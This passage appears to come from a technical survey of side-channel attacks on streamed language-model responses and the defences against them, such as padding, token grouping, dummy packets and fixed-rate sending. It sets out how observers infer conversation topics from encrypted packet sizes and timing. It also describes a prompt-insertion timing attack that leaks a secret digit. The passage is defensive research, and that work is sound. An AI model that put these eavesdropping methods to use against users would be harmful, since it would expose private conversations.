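A provider might try to save bandwidth by padding each token, rather than each packet, to a standard length. This stops the attack by Weiss and colleagues, which needs the lengths of individual tokens, but not the attack on speculative decoding. If every token takes up 16 bytes, a packet with one token has 16 bytes of payload and a packet with three has 48. An observer can divide the payload size by 16 to get the number of tokens, which reveals how many guesses the model accepted.

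When Wei and colleagues gave every token the same length, their attacker still identified about 80% of the questions with BiLD and 40% to 50% with LADE at a temperature of 0.3. At a temperature of 1.0, the figures were about 30% and 20%. To hide the number of tokens in a packet, the server has to pad every packet to fit the most tokens it ever sends at once.

Sending those tokens in separate packets does not hide the count either. Wei and colleagues set up their EAGLE server to send them separately because ChatGPT did, and placed it more than 1,500 miles from the client. The attacker added up the sizes of all packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of one another and treated the total as one round of guessing. If a provider padded each of those packets to a constant size, the attacker could still count the packets in each burst.

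### The cost on the wire

Packets in Wei and colleagues' tests held about 4.5 bytes of text on average, so padding that text to 1,024 bytes makes it roughly 230 times larger. The whole message grows by a smaller factor, because the 230-fold figure counts only the bytes of the tokens themselves. Wei and colleagues left out the rest of the message because its size differs between serving systems.

Real messages carry much more than the text. OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events* lists the fields in each message, which include an identifier for the answer, its creation time, the name of the model and the reason the model stopped. The server repeats most of this data with every token, which adds about 270 bytes with typical values. In Cloudflare's example, the data around each token takes up 91 bytes.

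The table shows how much larger the whole message becomes in each case, starting from 4.5 bytes of text. The increase includes the padding field's name and punctuation, which add 17 bytes in OpenAI's format and 7 in Cloudflare's.

| Padding | Message with a 270-byte envelope | Increase | Message with a 91-byte envelope | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 275 bytes | – | 96 bytes | – |
| Random, up to 48 bytes | 316 bytes | 1.15× | 127 bytes | 1.3× |
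| Constant, 100 bytes in total | 387 bytes | 1.4× | 198 bytes | 2.1× |
| Constant, 1,024 bytes in total | 1,311 bytes | 4.8× | 1,122 bytes | 12× |

With the larger envelope, random padding adds about 15% to the traffic, while constant padding to 1,024 bytes makes it almost five times as large. At 50 messages a second, a stream with constant padding uses about half a megabit per second. Few customers would notice that on a home connection, but a provider would pay for it on every stream. Neither kind of padding uses GPU time.

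The 1,024-byte size is also a worst case. Wei and colleagues chose it because some recent systems can accept up to 128 tokens in one round. A service that releases at most five tokens at a time could pad to about 100 bytes and hold back the end of any longer message until the next one. Wei and colleagues did not test this size, but messages of equal length reveal nothing through their individual lengths, whatever that length is. With a 270-byte envelope, padding to 100 bytes would use only about a quarter more traffic than random padding of up to 48 bytes, so it looks like the better choice for a service with a low limit on tokens per message.

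### Packet times stay the same

Padding does not change the time to first token, the gaps between messages, the total duration or the number of messages. The padding fields also cover only the answer, so an observer can still estimate the length of the prompt from the size of the customer's upload.

How much padding helps depends on the service. On the remote EAGLE server, the attacker identified 77.6% of questions from packet sizes but only 14.4% from timing alone, so constant padding would have removed most of the leak. But when McDonald and Bar Or used packet sizes and timing together against a model on Azure, random padding made their attack only slightly less accurate.

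## Sending tokens in groups and adding dummy packets

A server can change the number and timing of its messages, as well as their sizes, by holding several tokens and sending them in one packet, or by mixing fake packets into the stream.

### How grouping and dummy packets work

With token grouping, the server stores new tokens until it has $N$ of them or the answer ends, then joins them into one message, encrypts it and sends it. With groups of three, someone observing the encrypted traffic for the answer "The dog ran" sees one length, 11 bytes in total, and one arrival time, instead of three of each.

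Sending tokens in groups of $N$ lengthens the pauses the reader sees in proportion to $N$. If the model produces a token every 20 milliseconds, groups of five bring new text every 100 milliseconds and groups of 20 every 400 milliseconds. The average token waits for $(N-1)/2$ gaps, or 40 milliseconds with groups of five. At the extreme, the whole answer arrives in one packet and the service no longer streams. McDonald and Bar Or list turning off streaming as one precaution worried users can take.

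Grouping also reduces traffic, because several tokens share one envelope, the data that normally surrounds each token. With a 270-byte envelope and 4.5 bytes of text per token, sending five tokens separately takes about 1,375 bytes, while sending them in one message takes about 293.

On a service with speculative decoding, the protection depends on how the server defines a group. If the server sends a packet after every five rounds of guessing, the packet is larger when more guesses succeed, whereas if it waits for a fixed number of tokens, successful guesses make it send packets more often. With 40-millisecond rounds and groups of eight tokens, the server sends a packet every 80 milliseconds during a passage that gains four tokens per round, and every 320 milliseconds during one that gains a single token per round.

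To add dummy packets, the server waits for a random interval, sends a fake message of a realistic size, and repeats this until the answer ends. Encryption makes the fakes look like real messages to an observer, and the customer's software discards them. The dummy packets don't delay the real tokens, but they increase traffic, typically to two or three times its normal volume in the version that McDonald and Bar Or tested.

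The real packets keep their original sizes and times, so a patient observer can partly average out the dummies. Suppose a server adds about 1,000 dummies to an answer of 500 messages. If the dummies arrive independently at a constant average rate, their number has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. An observer who knows the rate can subtract the expected 1,000 from the total and estimate the number of real messages to within about 6%.

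### The Whisper Leak attack

Whisper Leak provides the most direct comparison of these defences. It tests whether an observer can pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering and used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it. For background traffic, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora.

They sent each version of the target question 100 times and each background question once, for a total of up to 21,716 conversations with each of 28 commercially hosted models. They added random extra spaces to make every prompt different, so that caching would not distort the timing. They then recorded the sizes of the encrypted records in each answer and the time between records.

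McDonald and Bar Or trained three classifiers on these recordings. LightGBM combines many small decision trees, and an LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence in order. The third was based on BERT, a pretrained language model, so they sorted the sizes and gaps into 50 ranges each and gave every range its own token. They trained each classifier on sizes alone, on gaps alone and on both, and kept 20 of the 100 phrasings for the test.

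They scored the results by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and AUPRC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% here because roughly half of the test conversations were on the topic.

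The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models and at least 97% on 17. The table shows the best scores for eight of the models. The last column gives the estimated precision when there are 10,000 background conversations for every one on the target topic and the classifier catches 10% of the conversations on that topic.

| Model and host | Tokens per message | Size and time | Size only | Time only | Precision at 10% recall |
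|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (Azure) | 1 | 93.4% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 0.3% |
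| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 1 | 77.5% | 74.9% | 57.6% | 0.1% |

For most models, packet sizes alone were enough for the attack. Timing alone never scored above 85.4%, but it mattered more where the provider already grouped tokens. With Claude 3 Haiku, sizes and timing each scored about 80% alone, and the two combined scored 91.2%.

Some providers were already grouping tokens, probably to reduce network messages and screen updates, but this did not reliably protect them. Qwen2.5 Plus sent more than four tokens per message and was still almost perfectly recognisable, while Nova Pro sent one at a time and was among the hardest to attack. All these measurements predate the fixes providers made in 2025.

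### Three defences against Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, grouping and dummy packets on GPT-4o mini, using sizes and times together.

| Defence | How they tested it | AUPRC without | AUPRC with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Live traffic from Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra traffic |
| Groups of five | Simulation on traffic from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives five tokens at a time |
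| Dummy packets | Simulation on traffic from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The researchers chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because it was highly vulnerable and the defences worked unusually poorly on it. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models they tried, where groups of five or more removed most of the risk. They could not explain why GPT-4o mini was different.

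The grouping simulation used recorded traffic. It merged packets that had arrived simultaneously, then replaced every $N$ packets with one whose size and time gap were the sums of the originals. Live services may not benefit as much, since the attack still worked on Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5 Plus, which already sent about five tokens per message.

The researchers simulated dummy packets by adding fake ones at random intervals that averaged half the usual gap between real packets. They drew the fake packets' sizes from a distribution fitted to the real sizes. When the attack used only packet sizes, its score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1 on Azure, but it did not fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the attack used only timing, its score fell by at most 8 percentage points for any of the eight models.

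The padding result comes from live traffic, but it is also uncertain. In the main experiment, attacks on the same Azure model scored no more than 93.4% without any defence. The scores from two sets of recordings of the undefended model therefore differed by almost as much as the scores with and without padding.

### Grouping on services that use speculative decoding

Wei and colleagues tested grouping on the same medical chatbot they had used to test padding. An observer tries to identify which of 50 questions a patient asked. The server collected the tokens from up to 20 rounds of guessing before sending each packet. The table compares the results with those for random padding of up to 24 bytes.

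| Speculative decoding scheme | No defence | 20 rounds per packet | Random padding, up to 24 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| REST | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 11.2% | 5.2% |

The two defences gave similar protection, although the attacker trained on 30 recordings of each question in the grouping test and 20 in the padding test. If a round takes 40 milliseconds, sending 20 rounds per packet makes new text appear only every 0.8 seconds. Padding of up to 24 bytes adds no delay and, with a 270-byte envelope, increases traffic by about a tenth. For this attack, padding is the better choice unless bandwidth is very scarce.

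Grouping also helped when the attacker had trained on differently worded questions. With 20 rounds per packet, the attacker's accuracy fell from 14% to 5.2% with LADE, from 40% to 17.6% with REST and from 20% to 4% with BiLD.

Grouping hides the detail within each packet but not the differences between packets, so some information still leaks. An answer that takes 400 rounds still produces 20 packet sizes. With REST, whose pattern of correct guesses is the steadiest, an attacker can still identify about half of the questions from these sizes.

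### When one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic

A fall in AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9% sounds minor. But AUPRC in these tests describes a sample in which about half the conversations were on the topic, and an internet provider looking for a rare topic would face a very different mix. If a classifier has recall $r$ and flags a share $f$ of background conversations by mistake, then with 10,000 background conversations for each target

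$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}$$

Because the false alarm rate $f$ is multiplied by 10,000, a tiny increase in it can make the attack useless for mass surveillance. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the classifier had an AUPRC of 97.1% and could identify 20% of its target conversations at an estimated precision of 100%. For GPT-4o mini on Azure, its AUPRC was 93.4% and it could identify 5% at the same estimated precision. When it identified 10%, precision fell to 2.3%, or about 43 false alarms for each correct flag.

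The defences lowered AUPRC by a similar amount, so they could make it much harder to pick out single conversations. This fits McDonald and Bar Or's judgement that Azure's padding leaves no practical risk, though they say in their paper that better attacks could change that. But they did not publish precision at 10,000 to 1 for any defended stream, and it cannbe worked out from AUPRC alone. The AUPRC for Claude 3 Haiku was 91.2%, lower than for Azure's GPT-4o mini, yet the classifier still caught 5% of the target conversations at an estimated precision of 100%.

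The estimates of 100% precision are also uncertain. The published figures fit a test with about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the total, because one false alarm among that many gives the 2.3% precision that recurs at 10% recall. A precision of 100% would then mean that the test produced no false alarms. At 95% confidence, one such result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to 13 in 10,000, which would reduce precision at 20% recall to 1.5%. Repeating the test on five different splits of the data narrows the range, but 2,340 conversations are too few to establish how a classifier would perform on millions. McDonald and Bar Or describe these figures as projections that call for caution.

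An observer can also do much better than these figures suggest by watching the same people for longer. Suppose a classifier catches 10% of conversations on a target topic and wrongly flags 1 in 2,340 of the others. One user in 10,000 has 20 conversations on the topic, everyone else has 20 on other subjects, and the classifier's errors are independent. If the observer reports only users with at least two flagged conversations, they have a 61% chance of catching the target and can expect about 0.35 false reports among the other users. About 64% of reported users would be targets, whereas only 2.3% of individually flagged conversations would be on the topic.

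Prior suspicion has a similar effect. If the observer watches only a small group of activists, for example, and one in 100 of their conversations is on the topic, the same classifier has a precision of about 70%. A small fall in AUPRC can therefore give valuable protection against indiscriminate monitoring but much less to someone already under suspicion.

Attackers can also collect more data. McDonald and Bar Or recorded 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Azure, and every classifier they tested improved as they gave it more of the recordings. The BERT-based classifier improved most.

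### Attacks on streams that already have defences

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, attacked services whose streams were already grouped or padded before reaching the user. They sent prompts about ten diseases and ten types of contract clause, then trained an LSTM to recognise the topic from the number of tokens and the length of the text in each packet. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table shows five of the six services they attacked. vLLM is widely used software for running models, and they set it up themselves with speculative decoding.

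| Service | Tokens per packet | Medical topics | Legal topics | Token counts alone (medical / legal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 1 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 73.3% / 54.5% |
| DeepSeek's API | 1 to 3 | 93.7% | 88.7% | 72.6% / 53.8% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o's API | 1 | 92.0% | 89.2% | 11.2% / 10.5% |
| GPT-4o's API | Usually 2 | 73.0% | 80.7% | 11.0% / 10.1% |
| Qwen3-32B on vLLM, API | Varies | 87.4% | 85.6% | 76.5% / 60.9% |

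An application can easily undo grouping, as the two GPT-4o rows show. OpenAI's API sent most tokens in pairs, but the chatbot's web framework sent each token to the user separately. This raised the attacker's accuracy by 19 percentage points on medical topics and 9 on legal ones. Zhang and colleagues found that popular web frameworks did not support padding or grouping, so many applications lose the protection their model provider has added.

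The last column indicates how accurate the attack would be if padding hid all the text lengths. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, padding reduced the attack's accuracy to what it achieved from token counts alone. For GPT-4o's API, that is no better than chance. DeepSeek's service predicts several tokens at once, so the number of tokens per packet varies with the text and still reveals the topic most of the time.

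NetEcho also tries to reconstruct whole conversations. The attacker builds a library of prompts, answers and recorded traffic, then finds the entries whose traffic most resembles the victim's. A local language model uses these as examples to write an answer whose tokens, or groups of tokens, have the observed lengths. Another model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the service, adds to the library those whose traffic best matches the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

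The attack counted as successful in the paper if the average similarity was at least 50%, and it met that standard on about 95% of 1,200 conversations. This is a low threshold, especially for the medical prompts, which followed a common format. Before any reconstruction, the semantic similarity between the retrieved medical examples and the victim's conversation was already 0.86 for answers and 0.94 for prompts, where 1 means identical.

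Grouping made a large difference on a stricter measure, which compares texts character by character. When the chatbot sent GPT-4o's tokens one at a time, the reconstructed answers scored 0.85 for medical topics and 0.86 for legal ones. When the API sent tokens in pairs, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.49, not far above the 0.32 and 0.42 for the retrieved examples. Pairing tokens therefore hid the wording of an answer much better than its topic.

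The evidence on dummy packets is less clear. Zhang and colleagues simulated them by copying existing packets to random places in the stream. With up to 20% more packets, the attack's accuracy on DeepSeek's API stayed around 94% for legal topics and 98% for medical ones. With 50% more, it fell to between 22% and 24%, and with twice as many packets it came close to chance. For the chatbot built on GPT-4o, accuracy was at least 82% with 50% more packets and fell to between 32% and 39% with twice as many.

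These drops are much larger than the ones McDonald and Bar Or found with more dummy packets. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they retrained their classifier on traffic with dummy packets, and an attacker who had not trained on such traffic would do worse. Some of the scores also vary erratically, which suggests unstable training. In the medical test on a vLLM chatbot, accuracy was 69% with 1% more packets, 94% with 5% more and 30% with 20% more.

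*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) describes an attacker who trained on defended traffic between AI agents. Dummy packets that increased bandwidth by 20% lowered the attacker's score only from 0.99 to 0.98, while random guessing would score 0.167. A few dummy packets therefore seem nearly useless, and although adding many may help, nobody has yet shown that this stops a well-prepared attacker on a chat service.

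### What remains after hiding one signal

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) examines which features of the traffic leak information. The researchers ran 10 models on their own servers and sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, recording 60,000 conversations. The prompts fell into six categories, such as summarising, coding and mathematics. For each model, they trained a classifier on 48 of the prompts and tested it on the other 12.

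Using only the answer's traffic, the classifier identified the category 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 59.0% without the packet-size features and to 60.1% without the timing features. Removing these features only roughly approximates a real defence, because they overlap with others, such as the total volume of data. Still, the results suggest that a defence aimed at sizes or times alone would leave most of the leak.

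It was even easier to tell which model had produced the traffic. The classifier was correct about 96% of the time with all features, and removing either the packet-size or the timing features made no difference. Most of the information was in bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction.

Pouryousef and colleagues tested two defences that leave the network traffic format alone, rewording the prompts and changing the temperature, and only against the attack that identifies the model. Rewording the prompts cut the attack's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. The classifier had learned from traffic with a fixed configuration, so an attacker who trained on varied prompts and temperatures might regain some of the lost accuracy. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that an effective defence has to reshape sizes, times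 and bursts together, but they did not test padding, grouping or dummy packets.

### Grouping and padding together

Grouping tokens offsets the bandwidth that padding adds. With a 270-byte envelope, a message with five tokens padded to a constant 100 bytes takes about 387 bytes, compared with 1,375 for five separate, unpadded messages. Even if the server padded each group to 1,024 bytes, the message would take 1,311 bytes, slightly less than the five separate messages. A provider that can accept a pause of about 100 milliseconds between pieces of text can therefore hide every packet's length without using more bandwidth.

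Zhang and colleagues found that the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combined token grouping with padding and sent packets of several thousand bytes. They considered these chatbots well protected and did not attack them.

An observer can still count the packets in a grouped stream and time their arrival. If each packet holds a fixed number of tokens, the count reveals the length of the answer to within one group, and the gaps between packets reveal how fast the model produced each group. To hide this timing, the server would have to send packets at fixed times, whether or not a group was ready.

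## Sending tokens at a fixed rate

If a server sends packets of one size at fixed intervals, an observer cannot tell how fast the model is producing text. This matters most on services that use speculative decoding, where text streams faster when it is easier to guess.

### What the pace of an answer gives away

Carlini and Nasr published the first attacks on this variation in 2024. In their simplest test, an observer had to tell whether a user had asked for the first 50 numbers in order or for 50 random numbers. Carlini and Nasr ran open-source models with several fast decoding methods and sent each prompt about 100 times to learn its usual pattern of gaps. They limited each answer to 150 tokens so the observer could not use its length. The observer guessed correctly almost every time.

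They then simulated users who wanted either medical advice or coding help. After eight further turns of conversation, the attack identified the topic 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the decoding method, but a single answer revealed considerably less.

The commercial models of the time also leaked information through timing. In June 2023, GPT-4 generated easy text, such as counting to 100, at the same speed as hard text, such as a program that tests for prime numbers. OpenAI's April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo generated the easy text twice as fast as the hard text. Even on GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable OpenAI model in the study, the attack distinguished the two number prompts with 94.7% accuracy.

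Claude 3 Opus's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which blurred the timing and limited the attack's accuracy to 60%. Each token came in its own JSON object of about 150 bytes, so a packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. When Carlini and Nasr used this to correct for the grouping, accuracy rose to 100%. A provider therefore can't protect the timing of tokens without also hiding packet sizes.

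Carlini and Nasr also described an attacker who can add text to a victim's prompt but cannot read the answer. If the prompt contains a secret number, the attacker can add a question about whether its first digit is a 7, worded so awkwardly that the small draft model always answers "no" while the large model usually answers correctly. If the digit is a 7, the large model rejects the draft and the second token arrives late. With the best wording they found, this delay showed with 97.2% accuracy whether the guess was right.

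Later results suggest that timing is a much weaker signal when the observer must choose among many possibilities. Using timing alone on the remote server, Wei and colleagues correctly picked the patient's question out of 50 14.4% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 4.8% at 1.0, compared with 2% by chance. They then simulated a busy server by drawing the duration of each decoding round from a log-normal distribution, which occasionally produces very long values. The best timing result fell to 6.4%, while the attack on packet sizes worked as well as before.

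The test under simulated load may understate the risk, because the attack used timing patterns recorded on a quiet server. An observer who also recorded at busy times might do better. But timing patterns can go out of date. Carlini and Nasr's attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly dropped to chance accuracy after about a month, probably because OpenAI changed how it served the model. Their attack on Claude still worked after the same period.

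Observers can also combine timing with other signals. In *Wiretapping LLMs*, Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied the bursts and pauses that speculative decoding produces. Their classifiers recovered about 70% of conversation topics, according to Zhang and colleagues. Timing matters less than packet size on most services, but it is the main signal left within the stream once a provider pads every packet to the same length.

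### Three ways to even out the pace

A model that takes 30 milliseconds per step and produces an average of 2.5 tokens per step finishes a 500-token answer in 200 steps, or 6 seconds. This example assumes that the server already pads every packet to a constant size.

The provider could turn speculative decoding off. The model would then generate one token per step and need 500 steps, so the answer would take 15 seconds. (This ignores the small amount of time saved per step when there are no guesses to check.) This defence would use more GPU time and make the user wait longer. It would also mean giving up a widely used optimisation. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Google uses speculative decoding in its search engine's AI summaries and that vLLM, SGLang and other serving software have it built in.

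Turning off speculative decoding also doesn't make the gaps between tokens perfectly even, because a step takes longer when another customer's long prompt is in the batch. The provider would also have to give up other methods that do less work on easy text. Carlini and Nasr's examples include mixture of depths, in which the model skips some layers that aren't needed.

A second option keeps speculation but holds tokens in a buffer at the gateway, which releases one every 30 milliseconds. The GPU still finishes in 6 seconds and can move on to other requests, but the user waits 15 seconds. To the observer, the stream looks the same as it would without speculation. Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a similar defence that spreads the tokens from each round over the time the round takes. It would limit how many go out per round and hold any extras for later rounds.

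The third option is to send one fixed-size packet in each time slot, containing whatever tokens are ready, if any. The user gets the whole answer in about 6 seconds, but this method adds network traffic.

| Option | Time for 500 tokens | Who bears the cost | What the observer still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timing defence | 6 s | Nobody | Every gap and the total duration |
| Speculation off | 15 s | GPU and user | Number of tokens; steps slowed by other requests |
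| One token every 30 ms | 15 s | User | Number of tokens; any gaps when the buffer is empty |
| One fixed-size packet every 30 ms | 6 s | Network | Total duration |

With fixed slots, the stream's duration depends on the number of tokens and how easily the model guessed them. A 6-second stream could be 500 tokens of ordinary text or 200 tokens of text where every guess failed. With one token per tick, an observer can calculate the exact number of tokens from the duration.

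### When the buffer runs dry

A provider might try to speed up the second option by releasing tokens more often than once per step. This risks buffer underflow, where the buffer is empty when a token is due.

Let $s$ be the length of a step, $\tau$ the time between releases, and $A_k$ the number of tokens the model has produced after $k$ steps. By then the schedule calls for $ks/\tau$ tokens, so the stream stalls if

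$$A_k < \frac{ks}{\tau}$$

Every step yields at least one token, so $A_k$ is never less than $k$. The buffer therefore never runs out of tokens if $\tau$ is at least as long as the longest step. This choice is safe but no faster than decoding without speculation.

Suppose the gateway instead releases a token every 15 milliseconds, which would deliver the example answer in 7.5 seconds. It sends two tokens per step while the model produces an average of 2.5, so the buffer grows by half a token per step. If the model then reaches a list of unusual drug names and every guess fails for 20 steps, it produces only 20 tokens while the gateway needs 40. The buffer must already hold the other 20, which take 40 ordinary steps, or 1.2 seconds, to accumulate. If the drug names come near the start of the answer, the stream stalls and the observer learns where the difficult text is.

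Delaying the first token does not solve the problem. In the worst case, every guess fails and the model takes 15 seconds to produce the 500 tokens. To guarantee that the stream never stalls, the gateway would have to hold the first token for 7.5 seconds, and the last token would still arrive after 15 seconds.

Other customers' requests can also empty the buffer. A long prompt that joins the batch can stretch a step to more than 150 milliseconds, as it did in Sun and Xiao's tests. If the buffer is nearly empty when this happens, the stream will miss several releases.

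Carlini and Nasr propose sending an empty message whenever no token is ready. This hides the stall from someone watching the network traffic, provided the empty message is the same size as the others. The reader may still notice a pause in the text.

### The rate can be a leak too

Giving each request its own rate would reveal how predictable the answer's text is, even if all the gaps within the answer were equal. A provider might want to do this because predictable text comes out faster. For example, it might send a token every 12 milliseconds for an answer full of standard code and every 25 milliseconds for an unusual medical question. A choice among three rates can leak up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits per answer, which can add up over a long conversation. Changing the rate in the middle of an answer, for instance whenever the buffer fills up, leaks more.

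Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues (2019) state in *Pacer* that a sender may use different schedules for different kinds of traffic, but only if it chooses between them using information that is not secret. For a language model service, the choice could depend on the time of day, or on which model the customer is using if the provider doesn't mind observers knowing that. It should not depend on the prompt, the answer or the number of accepted guesses.

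The rule allows a sender to slow down when the network is congested. An observer on the network can already see the congestion, so the slower rate reveals nothing new about the text.

### What fixed slots cost

Slot length determines the added delay and the amount of traffic. A token that becomes ready at a random moment waits half a slot on average. The table shows the delay and traffic for the 6-second answer, using the 270-byte envelope and 4.5 bytes of text per token from earlier examples. The padded text takes up 100 bytes per packet in the shorter slots and 200 bytes in the 100-millisecond slots, and the padding field adds another 17 bytes.

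| Sending pattern | Packets | Average added wait | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unpadded message per step | 200 | 0 | 56 kB |
| A slot every 10 ms | 600 | 5 ms | 232 kB |
| A slot every 30 ms | 200 | 15 ms | 77 kB |
| A slot every 100 ms | 60 | 50 ms | 29 kB |

Very short slots waste bandwidth because two thirds of the packets are empty. With 100-millisecond slots, each packet carries about eight tokens. This saves more in per-packet overhead than the padding adds, so the defended stream uses about half as much bandwidth as the undefended one. Text appears ten times a second, and the answer finishes at most a tenth of a second late. If a slot can't hold all the waiting text, the server carries the rest over to the next one.

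Carlini and Nasr used the gaps between GPT-4o's packets to estimate how much bandwidth and delay their version of fixed-rate sending would add. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase bandwidth by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds would increase bandwidth by less than 10% and add 4 to 13 milliseconds of delay per token.

The estimate for an 80-millisecond interval looks too optimistic. The design sends at most one token per message. If 100 messages a second is 1.5 to 4 times the real traffic, GPT-4o was sending roughly 25 to 67 messages a second. A server sending one message every 80 milliseconds sends only 12.5 a second, so it would keep falling further behind. That interval is practical only if each packet can carry all the waiting tokens. The average wait would then be nearer 40 milliseconds, which is still a small delay for someone reading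 an answer.

Carlini and Nasr expected a constant rate to stop their attacks completely, because if all the packets have the same size and spacing, an attacker can measure only when the stream starts, how fast it runs and when it ends. They did not report trying the attacks on a defended stream.

### Making the slots look identical

The server can start the slots as soon as the request arrives and send empty packets until the first token is ready. This hides the time to first token from a network observer, who could otherwise use it to infer the length of the prompt or a cache hit. If the server waits for the first token before opening the stream, the observer can still measure that delay. With 100-millisecond slots, half a second of prefill would add only five packets. Pacer's schedules also start when a request arrives.

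An empty packet has to look the same as a full one to anyone watching the network. Mehta and colleagues point out that the receiver must acknowledge both kinds in the same way, so the sender has to add the padding before it hands the data to the transport protocol. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QUIC, a transport protocol that many websites use. QUIC can add padding itself, but a receiver does not acknowledge packets that contain only padding, so an observer could identify them. A language model service can avoid this by sending an ordinary message with an empty text field.

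The packets also have to leave on time. If the same program processes new tokens and sends the packets, a burst of accepted guesses could slightly delay the next packet and reveal what the slots are supposed to hide. Mehta and colleagues found that the delay before their software could send a packet was usually tens of nanoseconds but sometimes tens of microseconds. Pacer therefore prepares packets early and sends them at a set time. Delays of this size would be hard to notice across the internet, but a heavily loaded gateway could delay packets by much more.

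Fixed slots protect only against an attacker who cannot decrypt the stream. A co-tenant who times their own request can see which packets are empty, and so roughly when each token was ready. Mehta and colleagues make the same distinction between Pacer and the predictive schedules of Askarov, Zhang and Myers. With the predictive schedules, the client can recognise dummy packets, so each wrong prediction leaks something. When the attacker cannot recognise them, a poorly chosen schedule wastes bandwidth or time but does not leak.

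Sending tokens in fixed slots within each answer would also leave the pattern of requests visible, including the number of calls, the pauses between them and the size of each upload. This matters for AI agents that call a model many times during one task. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs and analysing contracts. Their classifier identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic up to 90.7% of the time.

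### Evidence from video and web traffic

Tests of complete traffic shapers built for other services show that the approach can work outside a simulation. One of these, Pacer, runs on cloud servers and shapes traffic outside the application that holds the secrets. Mehta and colleagues proved, in a formal model of the system, that an attacker who observes the traffic's shape learns nothing about the protected data.

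They also tried to identify which of four videos a client was watching. Without protection, a neural network was right more than 99% of the time. With Pacer, it did no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

This protection had a fairly high overhead. On a medical website, Pacer reduced the maximum number of requests the server could handle by 14.4% and made responses take 10 to 18 times as long. A faster setting made them take only 3 to 5 times as long but reduced the server's capacity by about 30%. Padding made web pages an average of 142.8% larger and had an average overhead of 4 times for videos. Mehta and colleagues limited the overhead by sorting pages and videos into groups of similar size and hiding only which member of a group the client had requested. Viewers noticed no difference, because video players download several seconds ahead.

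NetShaper allows a small, measurable leak to reduce overhead. At regular intervals, it counts the bytes waiting to be sent, adds a random number to the count, and sends the resulting number of bytes. If the random number is positive, it fills the difference with dummy data. If the number is negative, it holds some real data for a later interval.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a method that statisticians use to publish totals without exposing individual records. Take two streams $x$ and $y$ whose traffic differs by no more than a set amount within a set time. For every set $A$ of traffic patterns that an observer might see,

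$$P(A \mid x) \le e^{\lambda}\,P(A \mid y) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a very small number and $\lambda$ is the privacy loss, which most papers call $\varepsilon$. If the two streams are equally likely, this limits the observer's advantage to

$$\frac{e^{\lambda} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\lambda} + 1}$$

A privacy loss of 1 therefore limits the advantage to about 0.46, so an attacker guesses right at most 73% of the time. But every interval reveals a little more, and with settings that give a loss of 1 over five seconds, Sabzi and colleagues calculate a loss of 8.92 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour. At 8.92, the limit on the advantage is 0.9997, so the guarantee no longer rules out an almost perfect attack.

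In practice, much less noise was enough to stop the classifiers tested against NetShaper. The best one recognised videos with 99% accuracy on ordinary traffic but failed even when the privacy loss was as high as 1,000, although a loss of 200 already gives no meaningful formal guarantee. NetShaper's low-noise settings therefore rely on attackers not having a much better classifier, as random padding does.

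NetShaper's delay depends mainly on the interval. Small responses took an average of 30 milliseconds with 10-millisecond intervals, 51 with 50-millisecond intervals and 77 with 100-millisecond intervals. NetShaper used about a thousandth as much extra bandwidth as a constant-rate sender that always transmitted enough data for 1,000 clients at peak load, however few were connected.

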